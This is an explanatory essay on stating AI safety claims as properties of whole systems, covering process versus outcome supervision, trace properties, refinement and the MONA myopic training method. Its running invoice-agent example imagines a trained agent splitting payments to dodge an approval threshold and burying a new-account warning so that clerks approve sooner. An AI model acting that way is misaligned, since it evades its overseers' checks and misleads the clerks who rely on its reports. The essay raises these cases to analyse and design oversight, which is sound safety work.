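# Stating AI safety claims as properties of a whole system

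## Agents assembled from parts and agents trained as a whole

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system will not do some particular harm, together with a reason to believe it. In 2022 and 2023, several groups of researchers looked for that reason in how the system is built. They proposed building AI agents from separate parts, such as one that plans and another that acts, each with a job small enough for a person to inspect. A component claim is a statement about one such part, for example "the planner only plans".

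Since then developers have come to rely more on training. They let a whole system attempt a task, score the result, and adjust the system to score higher next time. An agent trained this way may have no separate planner, or it may have a part called the planner that also does other jobs. The question is then which of the old claims developers can restate as system properties, meaning properties defined for the whole system, its training signal or the function it computes, without naming internal parts.

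### Models, scaffolds and training

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute how probable each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far. To produce text, software picks a fragment, appends it and runs the computation again. Developers first set the weights by pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of existing text. A call is one run from an input to a finished answer. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless software puts it into the next input.

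A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a language model several times, gives each call a role and passes results between the calls. A role can be just a line of instructions at the top of the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffold" more broadly, for all the tools and code that connect a model to the world. Engineers often call the same software a "harness". The report describes an AI agent as a model set up to plan, reason and use tools repeatedly in pursuit of a goal.

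After pre-training comes post-training, where reinforcement learning does much of the work. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-reward attempts become more probable. In the simplest version, known as the policy gradient, an attempt with actions a₁ to a_T and total reward R shifts the weights in proportion to

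R × (∇ log π(a₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_T))

Here π(aₜ) is the probability the model gave the action it took at step t, and ∇ is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The same R multiplies every term, so a search at step 2 and a payment at step 40 both become more likely if the attempt ended well, whether or not the search made sense on its own.

The reward can come from people or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's outputs, and usually a second model learns to predict their judgements so that it can supply rewards in bulk. The choice of grader doesn't settle what gets graded, since a person may mark every line of a calculation or only the final answer.

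End-to-end training adjusts all the learned parts of a system together to improve one measure of its final result. Suppose one network summarises documents and a second answers questions from the summaries. If the developer trains the two separately, the summariser learns to write what people consider a good summary. With end-to-end training, it learns to write whatever helps the second network answer correctly, whether or not that is a summary.

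### Ought's case for supervising the process

Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued for keeping the parts separate in its 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. The post contrasts two ways of building a machine-learning system, with mixtures possible in between. A process-based system divides a task into steps that people understand and supervise directly. With an outcome-based system, developers optimise the whole end to end and supervise only the final result.

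One of Ought's examples is an adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns to choose trades, product launches and hires from the returns that followed, so it comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly. A mixed design would imitate human choices but use predictions of long-term results to choose among several that look equally sound. Ought expected most real systems to be mixtures like this.

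One of Ought's two reasons for preferring process was that it could make AI useful for tasks whose outcomes take too long to observe. Nobody can train a forecaster on the thirty-year consequences of a policy, because the data will not exist for thirty years. But people do trust some work without a record of past outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them. To build AI systems that people could trust in the same way, Ought wanted to break long tasks into short ones that are meaningful by themselves, an approach called factored cognition, and then collect human demonstrations and feedback for each short task.

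The other reason is safety. Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers reward a proxy, which does not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. As systems become more capable, tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution will at some point become an easier way for them to raise the score than doing the work. If every component instead came with an argument that it would fill its role well, and was not shaped by the final score, optimization for that score could not lead to disaster. Ought called this "safety by construction". It also wanted to limit each component's opaque computation and unreadable memory, which would leave less room to hide extensive knowledge. Small amounts of outcome-based optimization could remain, because Ought thought that people would probably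 be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the world.

The argument depends on how well the supervisor judges the steps. The supervisor's approval is also a measure, and a supervisor can approve a step that looks right but isn't. A reader's comment under *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* doubts the premise that assembled systems are easier to understand. The commenter expected to predict an ML system's failures, knowing only what it was optimized for and in what environment, better than those of an equally capable hand-written program with thousands of lines of code.

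The first encouraging evidence for Ought's side came from mathematics. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (OpenAI, 2023) compared two grading models, one trained on feedback about each step of a solution and the other on feedback about final answers only. Each grader chose from many generated solutions to each test problem, picking the one it rated highest. The grader trained on steps picked solutions with correct answers more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. So in this domain the supposedly safer method did not reduce performance. But steps in school-competition problems are unusually easy to mark, and OpenAI did not know how far the result would apply beyond mathematics. The preference for judging steps in advance continued in later methods, including a training scheme called MONA.

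### MuZero: parts with names

Ought's main illustration of an outcome-based system was MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Its predecessor AlphaZero chose moves by searching through possible continuations of a game, and it had the rules: given a position and a move, a simulator computed the next position exactly. MuZero searches too, but it has to learn its own substitute for the simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

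- a representation function h, which turns the observations so far into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ);
- a dynamics function g, which takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ);
- a prediction function f, which turns a hidden state into a policy (a probability for each next move) and a value (an estimate of how well things will go), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

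MuZero's three functions are trained jointly, although they resemble separate parts for perceiving, modelling the world and judging positions. The training objective sums the errors in predicted reward, value and policy over K = 5 imagined steps, along with a standard penalty on large weights. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce this total. No term compares the hidden state with the real board, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

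Ought concluded that the networks "need not capture interpretable dynamics or state". Two later studies looked at what they do capture. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on two small control problems and the Atari game Breakout, then used the learned models to predict how much reward different ways of playing would earn. The predictions were generally not accurate enough for this purpose, and they got worse the further the play departed from how the agent itself usually played. A safety inspector would want to know what would happen if the agent did something unusual, and the learned model would predict that poorly, despite being called a "world model".

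*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found more order in MuZero's hidden states. The study added a decoder, a network that reconstructs the visible game from the hidden state. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the decoded positions followed the real game well, although they blurred after many imagined steps. In three Atari games, the match held for about five steps, the number used in training, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout disappeared even sooner. MuZero still played well because its search corrected many of the errors. However, the training objective now included the decoder's accuracy, which pushed the networks toward hidden states that could be decoded. When parts are trained together, a part's function can drift from what its name suggests, but it doesn't have to, and an outsider has to test each part to find out how far it has drifted.

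### The pull towards end-to-end training

Ought did not expect good arguments to keep systems modular. It described outcome-based optimization as an attractor, a state that is hard for a system to leave. A team starts with a meaningful division of labour and tracks some overall metric, which it could nearly always improve by training the parts together. At some point it does. In Ought's phrase, this "messes with the meaning of the components", and soon nobody can interpret them in isolation. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced structured ones.

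Ought hoped for an opposing attractor, in which an advanced process-based system would preserve the distinct roles of its components. If one part proposed changing some weights merely because the change raised the overall score, an evaluating part would reject the proposal for blurring a component's role. Ought says this attractor is much narrower than the first. It protects only one system at a time, and it requires a fairly sharp distinction between components with a clear role and components without one. A commenter asked why anyone maintaining a commercial system would install such an evaluator. The commenter thought economics was a better hope for modularity, because a robotics company can buy general vision and movement networks more cheaply than it can train one network for its particular arm.

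By 2026 end-to-end training had come to determine much of what happens inside the model, though developers still built scaffolds around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains in capability had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Developers now use such training to prepare models for office work. In March 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer, Virtual Collaborator (Cowork)* to build reinforcement learning environments for training its Claude models on the workflows of real organisations.

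Developers have also begun to train how agents divide up work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, takes Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the clearest public case. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator, a model that splits up a job and hands out the pieces, and reported teams of up to 100 sub-agents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement of whether their makers train the coordination. An outsider therefore could not tell from a diagram of such a product which of its roles training has shaped.

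An agent with a fixed workflow can also be trained on outcomes. *AgentJet* (2026) describes a financial research agent that must first write an outline without access to tools, then gather evidence and write its report. Reinforcement learning left this two-phase workflow in place but changed the model that carries it out, raising the agent's score on a research benchmark from 0.127 for the untrained base model to 0.476.

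Elsewhere scaffolds have become more general. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had written it under a researcher's direction, using a specialised platform that tracked how each statement broke down into smaller ones. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a repeat without the platform or the direction. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running the same model, shared a code repository and a database and finished in 28.7 hours. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas proved in the earlier project, so the two runs are not a clean comparison. Apart from these materials and the roles of lead and helper, the agents had no guidance on how to prove the theorem or organise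 themselves. The scaffold still restricted their actions. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

Roles in these teams can be temporary. In *SwarmBench* (2026), the defining feature of an agent swarm is that the orchestrator creates its sub-agents during the run, so no list of them exists beforehand. The scaffold in *ArcticSwarm* (2026) replaces a sub-agent's instructions and tools at every assignment, so the same long-lived process can be a "browsing agent" in one assignment and a "reviewer" in another. Clear interfaces still help, however. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers.

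### An agent that pays invoices

Paying bills is a useful test case because the task is dull, the harm is easy to picture and companies already sell agents for it. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes software "workers" that read invoices, match them to purchase orders, execute payouts and ask a person about decisions outside preset limits. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust began a live pilot in October 2026 in which agents complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' websites.

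Suppose a firm receives its invoices by email and wants an agent to pay them. Most messages are genuine, but now and then a fraudster poses as a supplier and announces a new bank account.

In the assembled version, a scaffold connects three separately trained language models: a planner, a reader and a payer. The planner receives the firm's instruction, "pay this week's invoices that match an order", and asks the reader to go through the mail. The reader opens each message and reports in a sentence, for instance that Harrow Paper wants $1,840 for order 2217, payable to the account ending 5521. The planner draws up a list of payments from these reports. A clerk approves the list, and the payer enters the payments at the bank.

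The trained version is a single model with tools for searching the mailbox, opening attachments, looking up orders and sending money. Its developer ran it through thousands of simulated months of correspondence and rewarded it at the end of each month for invoices paid correctly and on time, with deductions for wrong or duplicate payments. Whether the model writes out a plan before it acts or pays as soon as it reads a message depends on what scored well in training. The firm can still use the scaffold around the model to cap payments or hold them for approval.

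The designer of the assembled version could offer the firm six component claims:

1. Each module trains only on its own step. The reader learned from invoices with correct answers attached, and whether a payment later went through never affected its weights.
2. Each call does one short task and keeps no memory. Once the reader has reported on a message, the next call starts with nothing from the last.
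3. The module that reads outside mail cannot trigger a payment. The scaffold gives the reader no payment tool, and only the payer can log in to the bank.
4. Modules pass plain English to each other. Whatever the planner learns about an invoice, an accountant can read in the log.
5. A person approves the plan before the payer runs.
6. The planner only plans, and its goal is the text that the firm gave it. Hopes for the safety of language agents, which keep their goals and plans in readable sentences, rested on claims like this one.

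## How to state a safety claim about a whole system

Most of the six claims mention a reader, a planner or a payer, and the trained agent has none of these. Before looking for replacements, it helps to know the four things any safety claim must contain. The first is a system boundary, the line that separates the AI system from its tools, users and surroundings. The second is a property, something the system always or never does. The third is the set of conditions under which the property holds, and the fourth is a reason to believe the claim.

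### Taking one claim apart

The firm could make this claim about either version of its agent. The system is the model or models together with the scaffold, which holds the bank login. The property is that this system never sends money to an account that isn't in the firm's supplier register. The conditions are that only clerks can edit the register and that no other program can log in to the bank. The reason is that the scaffold checks that the receiving account is in the register before it forwards any payment.

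If the firm draws the boundary around the model alone, the claim becomes false, because a model that accepts a forged letter will ask to pay the new account, and only the scaffold stops the payment. If the firm draws the boundary wide enough to include the clerks, a fraudster who talks a clerk into changing the register has defeated the system, whereas under the original boundary he has only tampered with something outside it.

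A small change to the property can also make the fraud possible again. "The agent pays only invoices that match an order" sounds just as strict, but a fraudster can copy a genuine invoice and change only the bank account.

Conditions are easy to forget because they often hold for years. Suppose the firm later gives the agent a tool for updating suppliers' details. The agent can now add an account and then pay it, and every lookup will succeed. In *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby notes that certifiers of passenger aircraft assume nobody will perform aerobatics in them, yet the pilot Tex Johnston rolled a Boeing 707 twice at an airshow in 1955. Certifiers establish that an aircraft is "safe for a given application and environment".

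The firm might also base its belief on test results, for instance that the trained agent never paid an unlisted account in 10,000 simulated months. This statistical evidence covers only the model the developer tested, on mail resembling the test mail. It no longer applies once the developer changes the weights, whereas the scaffold's lookup works the same way for any model.

### Three places where a claim can avoid naming modules

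The register claim concerns the agent's behaviour at its boundary, where it receives messages and records and issues payments. An auditor can test the claim against the bank's log without knowing whether the agent contains three models or one.

A claim can instead be about the signal that reaches the weights in training, such as "No reward depended on whether a payment later went through." To check this, the firm needs the developer's training code and records, because the bank's log doesn't show it. Such a claim doesn't settle how the agent behaves, since a model that never earned a reward for paying a fraudster may still pay one by mistake. But it rules out one cause of bad behaviour, so it is most useful as partial support for a claim about behaviour.

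The last place is the function that the system computes, which maps every possible input to an output. "Changing only the wording of a message would not have changed which account received the money" is a claim about this function. It compares what the agent did with what it would have done, so a log of actual payments cannot show whether it is true. Limits on how long a system can compute between points that people can read also belong here. They depend on how the whole network carries out the function, but we can state them without saying what any particular layer is for.

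### Runs and sets of runs

Computer scientists have precise tools for the first and last kinds of claim. A trace is a record of one run of a system. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the final state forever if the program stops. A trace property is a set P of allowed runs. A system has the property if all its possible runs, the set T, are in P, written T ⊆ P.

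For an AI agent, a convenient trace is the list of its tool calls. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a method for enforcing rules on language-model agents, records each call with its arguments and result, and writes the rules as logical formulas over the list. The list for one run might show the invoice agent opening message 14, looking up order 2217, and paying $1,840 to the account ending 5521. The register rule allows a list if and only if every payment in it goes to an account that was in the register at the time. Both versions of the agent produce lists of tool calls, so one rule can cover both.

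The two basic kinds of trace property are safety and liveness. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point and can't be repaired afterward. The register rule is a safety property, because once money has gone to an unlisted account, no later step can make the run acceptable. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and however a run has begun, it can still continue in a way that satisfies the property. "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, and no log, however long, can refute it, because the payment might still come later. Adding a thirty-day deadline turns it into a safety property, because an invoice still unpaid on day 31 has permanently broken the rule.

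Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property P combines one property of each kind:

- Let S contain every run that never reaches a hopeless point, meaning a point from which no continuation belongs to P. This is a safety property.
- Let L contain the runs in P together with all the runs outside S. A run that belongs to both S and L must then belong to P, and every run in P belongs to both.
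- L is a liveness property. Take any unfinished run. If some continuation belongs to P, that continuation is in L. If none does, the run has already reached a hopeless point, so all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L.

Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one shows that the system starts in an acceptable state and that no single step can take it out of one. To prove a liveness property, one finds something that must run out, such as the stack of unpaid invoices. A firm usually wants both kinds because, as the newsletter *Computer Things* points out, an agent can satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing.

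Some requirements do not fit either kind, because no single run can meet or violate them by itself. Suppose the firm wants the average payment delay, over all possible runs, to stay under ten days. One run with a thirty-day delay may be fine if the others are quick. Or suppose one supplier must not be able to work out from the agent's conduct what a rival charges. Judging that requires asking what the agent would have done if the rival's price had been different.

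Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, used the term hyperproperty for a condition on a system's whole set of runs. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set H of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it when the system's own set of runs, T, is a member of H. Every trace property can be rewritten as a hyperproperty, but not every hyperproperty can be rewritten as a trace property. According to Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness all involve comparing several runs.

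The distinction affects what a tester can refute. One bad run refutes the register rule. Two runs can refute certain secrecy requirements, if they start from the same public information and then visibly differ. A checker can verify these requirements by treating two copies of the system, given different secrets, as one larger system that must never reach a visible difference. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any hyperproperty whose violations always show up in at most k unfinished runs becomes an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends the technique to a larger class of hyperproperties. But no finite set of runs can strictly refute the ten-day average requirement, because unseen runs might be quick enough to bring the average down.

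### Refinement and the secret bit

Programmers often start from a loose description of a system and make it more definite step by step. A new system refines an old one if every run of the new system was a possible run of the old one. If refinement preserved all safety claims, a developer could prove a claim once, for the loose version, and it would still hold after every later step.

This works for trace properties. If every run of the old system is allowed, and every run of the new system is also a run of the old system, then every run of the new system is allowed. In symbols, if T ⊆ P and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ⊆ P.

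Secrecy is different. Consider a program that holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and outputs a bit chosen by tossing a coin. A second program outputs the secret bit itself. Each run consists of a secret and an output, so there are four conceivable runs:

| Secret | Output | Possible for the coin program | Possible for the second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
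| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Both of the second program's runs are also runs of the coin program, so it refines the coin program and still satisfies the trace property "the output is a single bit". But it violates the secrecy requirement that the possible outputs must be the same whatever the secret is. The coin program meets this requirement because it can output either bit whether the secret is 0 or 1. The refinement removed the runs in which the output differs from the secret, so anyone who sees the second program's output knows the secret.

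Clarkson and Schneider give nearly the same example, but the difficulty is older than their paper. The computer scientist Morgan illustrates the "Refinement Paradox" with a secret that has two possible values. Ordinary refinement allows replacing it with a secret that has one possible value, but "something that can have only one value is no longer a secret".

The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it may pay approved invoices in any order, and suppliers can see when their money arrives. After an update, it always pays the suppliers the firm plans to keep next year before the others. Each of these orders was possible before the update, and every payment is still approved, but suppliers can now infer the firm's plans from the timing.

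A stricter kind of secrecy, observational determinism, does survive refinement. It requires that an observer see the same thing whenever the public starting information is the same, and removing runs cannot create a difference between those that remain. But the coin program fails this requirement because its output varies, even though it reveals nothing secret. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the requirement would also rule out much harmless variation in an agent's replies.

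The table leaves out how likely each run is. A program that outputs the secret 99 times in 100, and the opposite bit otherwise, has the same four possible runs as the coin program. It passes the secrecy test above while giving the secret away almost every time. Clarkson and Schneider can represent probabilities by writing them into the states, and a useful secrecy claim about a language model will have to include probabilities.

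### Why training is usually not a refinement

End-to-end training doesn't restrict a model to the behaviors it had before. The assembled invoice agent always waits for a clerk, but the trained one can open a message and pay at once, which is a new kind of run. Further training might lead it to split an $8,000 invoice into two $4,000 payments, because single payments above $5,000 must wait for approval and late payments reduce its reward.

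The proof about refinement does not by itself give the developer any assurance about the retrained model, whether or not training counts as adding possible runs. A language model assigns every possible next fragment of text at least a tiny probability, unless its software cuts off the unlikely ones. In a literal sense, then, the model could already have written any command, and training adds no possible runs. But the untrained model could then also have written a payment to any account, so it had no useful trace property to preserve. If we instead count only runs that are likely enough to matter, training does add runs, so the proof does not apply.

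The developer therefore has to enforce the trace property from outside the model or show again after training that it holds. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) enforces it from outside, with software that wraps around the language model and releases a tool call only if the trace would still obey the rules with that call added. The proof does not depend on the model's weights. It shows that if the trace obeyed the rules before a call, it obeys them afterwards, so every run that ends normally has obeyed them throughout.

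Refinement then becomes useful again. A hypothetical model that might attempt anything, placed behind the scaffold's register check, can produce every run the check allows. Any real model behind the same check, including every retrained successor, can produce only some of those runs, so it refines the hypothetical model and the register rule holds for it too. Secrecy about the firm's plans does not carry over, because the hypothetical model might pay in any order whatever the plans are, like the coin program, while a real model might choose the order based on the plans. The check also doesn't guarantee that invoices get paid, because the hypothetical model might do nothing.

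This security lasts only as long as the conditions do. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson writes that accidents often happen because a change to a system or its environment has broken the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. She calls for a new or updated analysis whenever the system or its environment changes, or someone reuses its components elsewhere. Retraining changes the system, even when the product's name and diagram stay the same.

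### Whether parts can be safe by themselves

Leveson has a more basic objection to component claims. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). An engineer can study a valve in isolation to find out how reliably it meets its specification, but not whether the plant is safe, because that depends on how the valve works with everything else.

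Leveson's example of the difference is the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The lander crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident because the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

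The assembled invoice agent can fail in the same way. Suppose a forged letter arrives with a new account number for Harrow Paper. The reader reports the number accurately, and the planner puts it on the list. The clerk sees that the amount matches order 2217 and approves the payment, and the payer sends the money to the listed account. Every step has worked as described. A system can also be safe with unreliable parts, at least against this fraud. A reader that accepts every forgery does no harm if there is a sound register check between it and the bank.

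STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, begins with the losses people want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, the arrangement of controllers and feedback that should prevent those states. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI.

Treating everything as one system is expensive. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, observed that aviation authorities had no established way to certify software separately from the aircraft it flies in. That discouraged companies from developing modules that they could largely certify once and use in many aircraft. He proposed assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component comes with a contract stating what it guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. In terms of traces, every run of the component that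 meets the assumptions must also meet the guarantee, which is essentially how *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) defines a contract.

*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Rockwell Collins, 2016) gives a small example with three components. A and B each assume an input below 20. A guarantees an output below twice its input, B guarantees an output below its input plus 15, and C adds two numbers. The engineer wants the whole system's output to be below 50 whenever its input is below 10. If A and B both receive the system's input and pass their outputs to C, an input below 10 satisfies both assumptions, so A's output is below 20, B's is below 25, and their sum is below 45. The engineer can show this without examining the inside of any component, and can replace B with any component that meets the same contract.

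This is still an argument about the system, so it answers Leveson better than a list of reliable parts would. Its weak point is the assumption that the contracts mention every way the parts affect one another. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby asks for evidence that the parts have no overlooked or unintended interfaces, for instance through shared resources or the machinery they control. He looks to frameworks that keep the parts separate even when some are faulty or malicious. Certifiers were cautious because of these interactions, and in *Compositional Certification* Rushby wrote that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed the compositional approach.

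Leveson's side accepts that separation can work when engineers build it in. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute the safety of air traffic control to its deliberately separated sectors and phases of flight, with limited and carefully controlled handovers between them. So the two sides disagree about how often interfaces capture everything that matters.

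Contracts between models that a developer trains together often won't keep holding. In an agent where a reader model reports on invoices to a planner model, the contract "reports what the invoice says" depends on how the reader behaved when somebody checked it. Joint training can change that behaviour and how the planner interprets the reports. It is better to put a contract at the boundary between the agent and the bank, since training does not change the bank's software. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) treats the whole agent as one component. In one of its examples, a policy service must supply valid authorisation information, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. Contracts at this level also help when outside conditions change. With the proofs in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an engineer who learns that a payment provider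 has changed its access policy can trace which contracts relied on the old one.

### Four questions for a restated claim

Anyone who turns a component claim into a system property can test the result with four questions:

1. Can one state it without naming a module?
2. Could it be false of a real system?
3. Can somebody check it?
4. Does it still rule out the original harm?

The harm here is the forged change of bank account. "The part of the network that plans never believes outside mail" fails as a claim about the whole system because it assumes the network has a planning part. The handbook for Leveson's method, as quoted in Eclipse's software documentation, similarly advises that statements of losses should not mention individual components or specific causes.

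The claim "The agent pays only the accounts that its training has disposed it to pay" names no module, but it is true of every trained agent, including one that pays fraudsters daily. "The agent never pays a criminal" could be false, but neither the scaffold nor an auditor can tell from a tool call who is behind an account.

Restatements that pass the first three questions deserve the most suspicion, because they look finished. For example, "No single payment exceeds $5,000 without approval" is a valid trace property that a few lines of software can enforce, but it doesn't prevent a payment to a fraudster who asks for $1,840.

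The register claim is better because it names no module, an agent without the lookup could violate it, and an auditor can check it by comparing the bank's log with the register's history. Meeting it stops the forged letter, as long as clerks confirm each new account by calling the supplier on a number they already had. It doesn't cover a registered supplier who bills for paper that never arrived, so the firm also needs a claim about deliveries.

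## Myopia as a limit on which consequences training rewards

The first of the designer's six claims was that each module trains only on its own step. The trained agent has no separate modules, but it still acts in steps, and its developer decides which rewards count towards which actions. So the developer could restate the claim without mentioning modules: "Training never reinforced an action because of what happened after that step." The restated claim is false of the agent as it stands, because the score at the end of each month reinforced everything the agent had done that month.

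Suppose the scaffold holds each payment until a clerk approves it, and the agent writes the clerk a short note. When the agent states plainly that a supplier has a new bank account, the clerk phones the supplier to check, and the payment often goes out late. When the agent mentions the new account only in the last line, the clerk approves the payment sooner. If fraud is rare in the simulated months, the agent gains more reward from punctual payments than it loses through the occasional wrong one, so training teaches it to leave the warning until the last line. Each note is accurate, and somebody reviewing the notes one at a time might see nothing wrong.

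Reward hacking means raising the score in a way the developer did not intend. Wording a note so that a clerk approves faster is a multi-step reward hack, because the wording raises the score only through the clerk's later decision. Myopic optimization is training that reinforces an action only for its immediate reward. Under it, the note would receive only the score a reviewer gave it, regardless of how quickly the clerk approved.

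### Two readings of process-based supervision

People have understood process-based supervision, the approach behind the first claim, in two ways. Ought saw it largely as a way to limit opaque processing by dividing a task into small pieces. That version depends on keeping the pieces separate, so a developer undermines it by training them together.

The other version comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who credits the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI system works on a project in a closed environment, without internet access or contact with people, and prints out a proposal for the next step. Occasionally, an auditor picks one of these proposals and judges how good it looks compared with the alternatives, without waiting to see how it turns out. Training uses the judgement to adjust the system's work on that one proposal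 and treats all earlier steps as fixed.

Karnofsky's rule allows the system to think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose sending one email, as long as no training signal passes through a period in which the system acted on the world and the consequences played out. Any money, influence or access the system gains from the email comes too late to raise its score, so training doesn't favour emails that bring such gains. Since the rule concerns only the path of the training signal, one large network can satisfy it as well as five small ones.

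Grading individual steps, as OpenAI's mathematics study did, does not by itself make training myopic. If the training algorithm credits each action with all the grades that follow it, an early step still earns more when it sets up good grades later. A developer has to decide whether to base rewards on foresight or on results and, separately, how far back to credit earlier steps for each reward.

### The ordinary objective and the myopic one

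Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned Karnofsky's kind of supervision into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything left to chance. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1, a reward at step 40 counts as much as one at step 1, so an action can raise the total just by setting up a success much later.

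MONA sets γ to zero, which removes every term after the first, and adds a new term to make up for the loss. In each situation s, training favours the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward from the environment. The second, rᴬ, is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. For the agent's note to the clerk, the immediate reward might be zero, and the approval would be a reviewer's opinion of whether the note will help the clerk decide well.

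In the policy gradient, the total reward R multiplied the term for every action in the run. MONA multiplies each term by that step's own reward instead:

r₁ ∇ log π(a₁) + … + r_T ∇ log π(a_T)

where each rₜ is now the sum of immediate reward and approval. A developer can get this effect by cutting each recorded run into one-step episodes before the usual update. Chatbot training in which people rate single replies already works in much the same way.

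An agent trained myopically can still carry out long plans, because the overseer's approval can reflect a forecast of later consequences. Suppose the approval rᴬ equals the total later reward that an expert would collect by taking over after the action. Adding the immediate reward rᴵ then gives the expected total from taking action a once and leaving the rest to the expert. The expert's own next action is one of the options, so the highest-scoring action scores at least as well as the expert's. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action at every step therefore earns at least as much, on average, as the expert would. If the expert plays optimally, so does the agent. Real overseers can only estimate such totals, so a MONA agent's performance depends on how good their forecasts are.

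### Control incentives in a causal diagram

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, as defined in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), to show which incentives the change removes. Such a diagram consists of variables joined by arrows that show what causes what and never form a loop. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities that the agent's training maximises), and the rest describe the surroundings. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

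In one example, a recommender system chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the system could gain by using its choice to influence the opinions. They say that it has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal way of deciding,

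E[U_{X_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

U is the utility that actually results. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the actual decision kept all its other effects. If this swap changes the expected utility, the agent's influence on X matters to its score.

Ruling out an incentive doesn't require computing these quantities. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility, so swapping X's value makes no difference. They propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original tastes. This removes the path through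 the user's opinions, but the system still does best by choosing posts that the user would like. This remedy is the special case of MONA that uses approval and no reward from the environment.

The main theorem about MONA applies the same test to a sequence of actions. Let s₂ be the state that action a₂ produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the diagram contains the path

a₂ → s₂ → s₃ → … → s₄₀ → r₄₀

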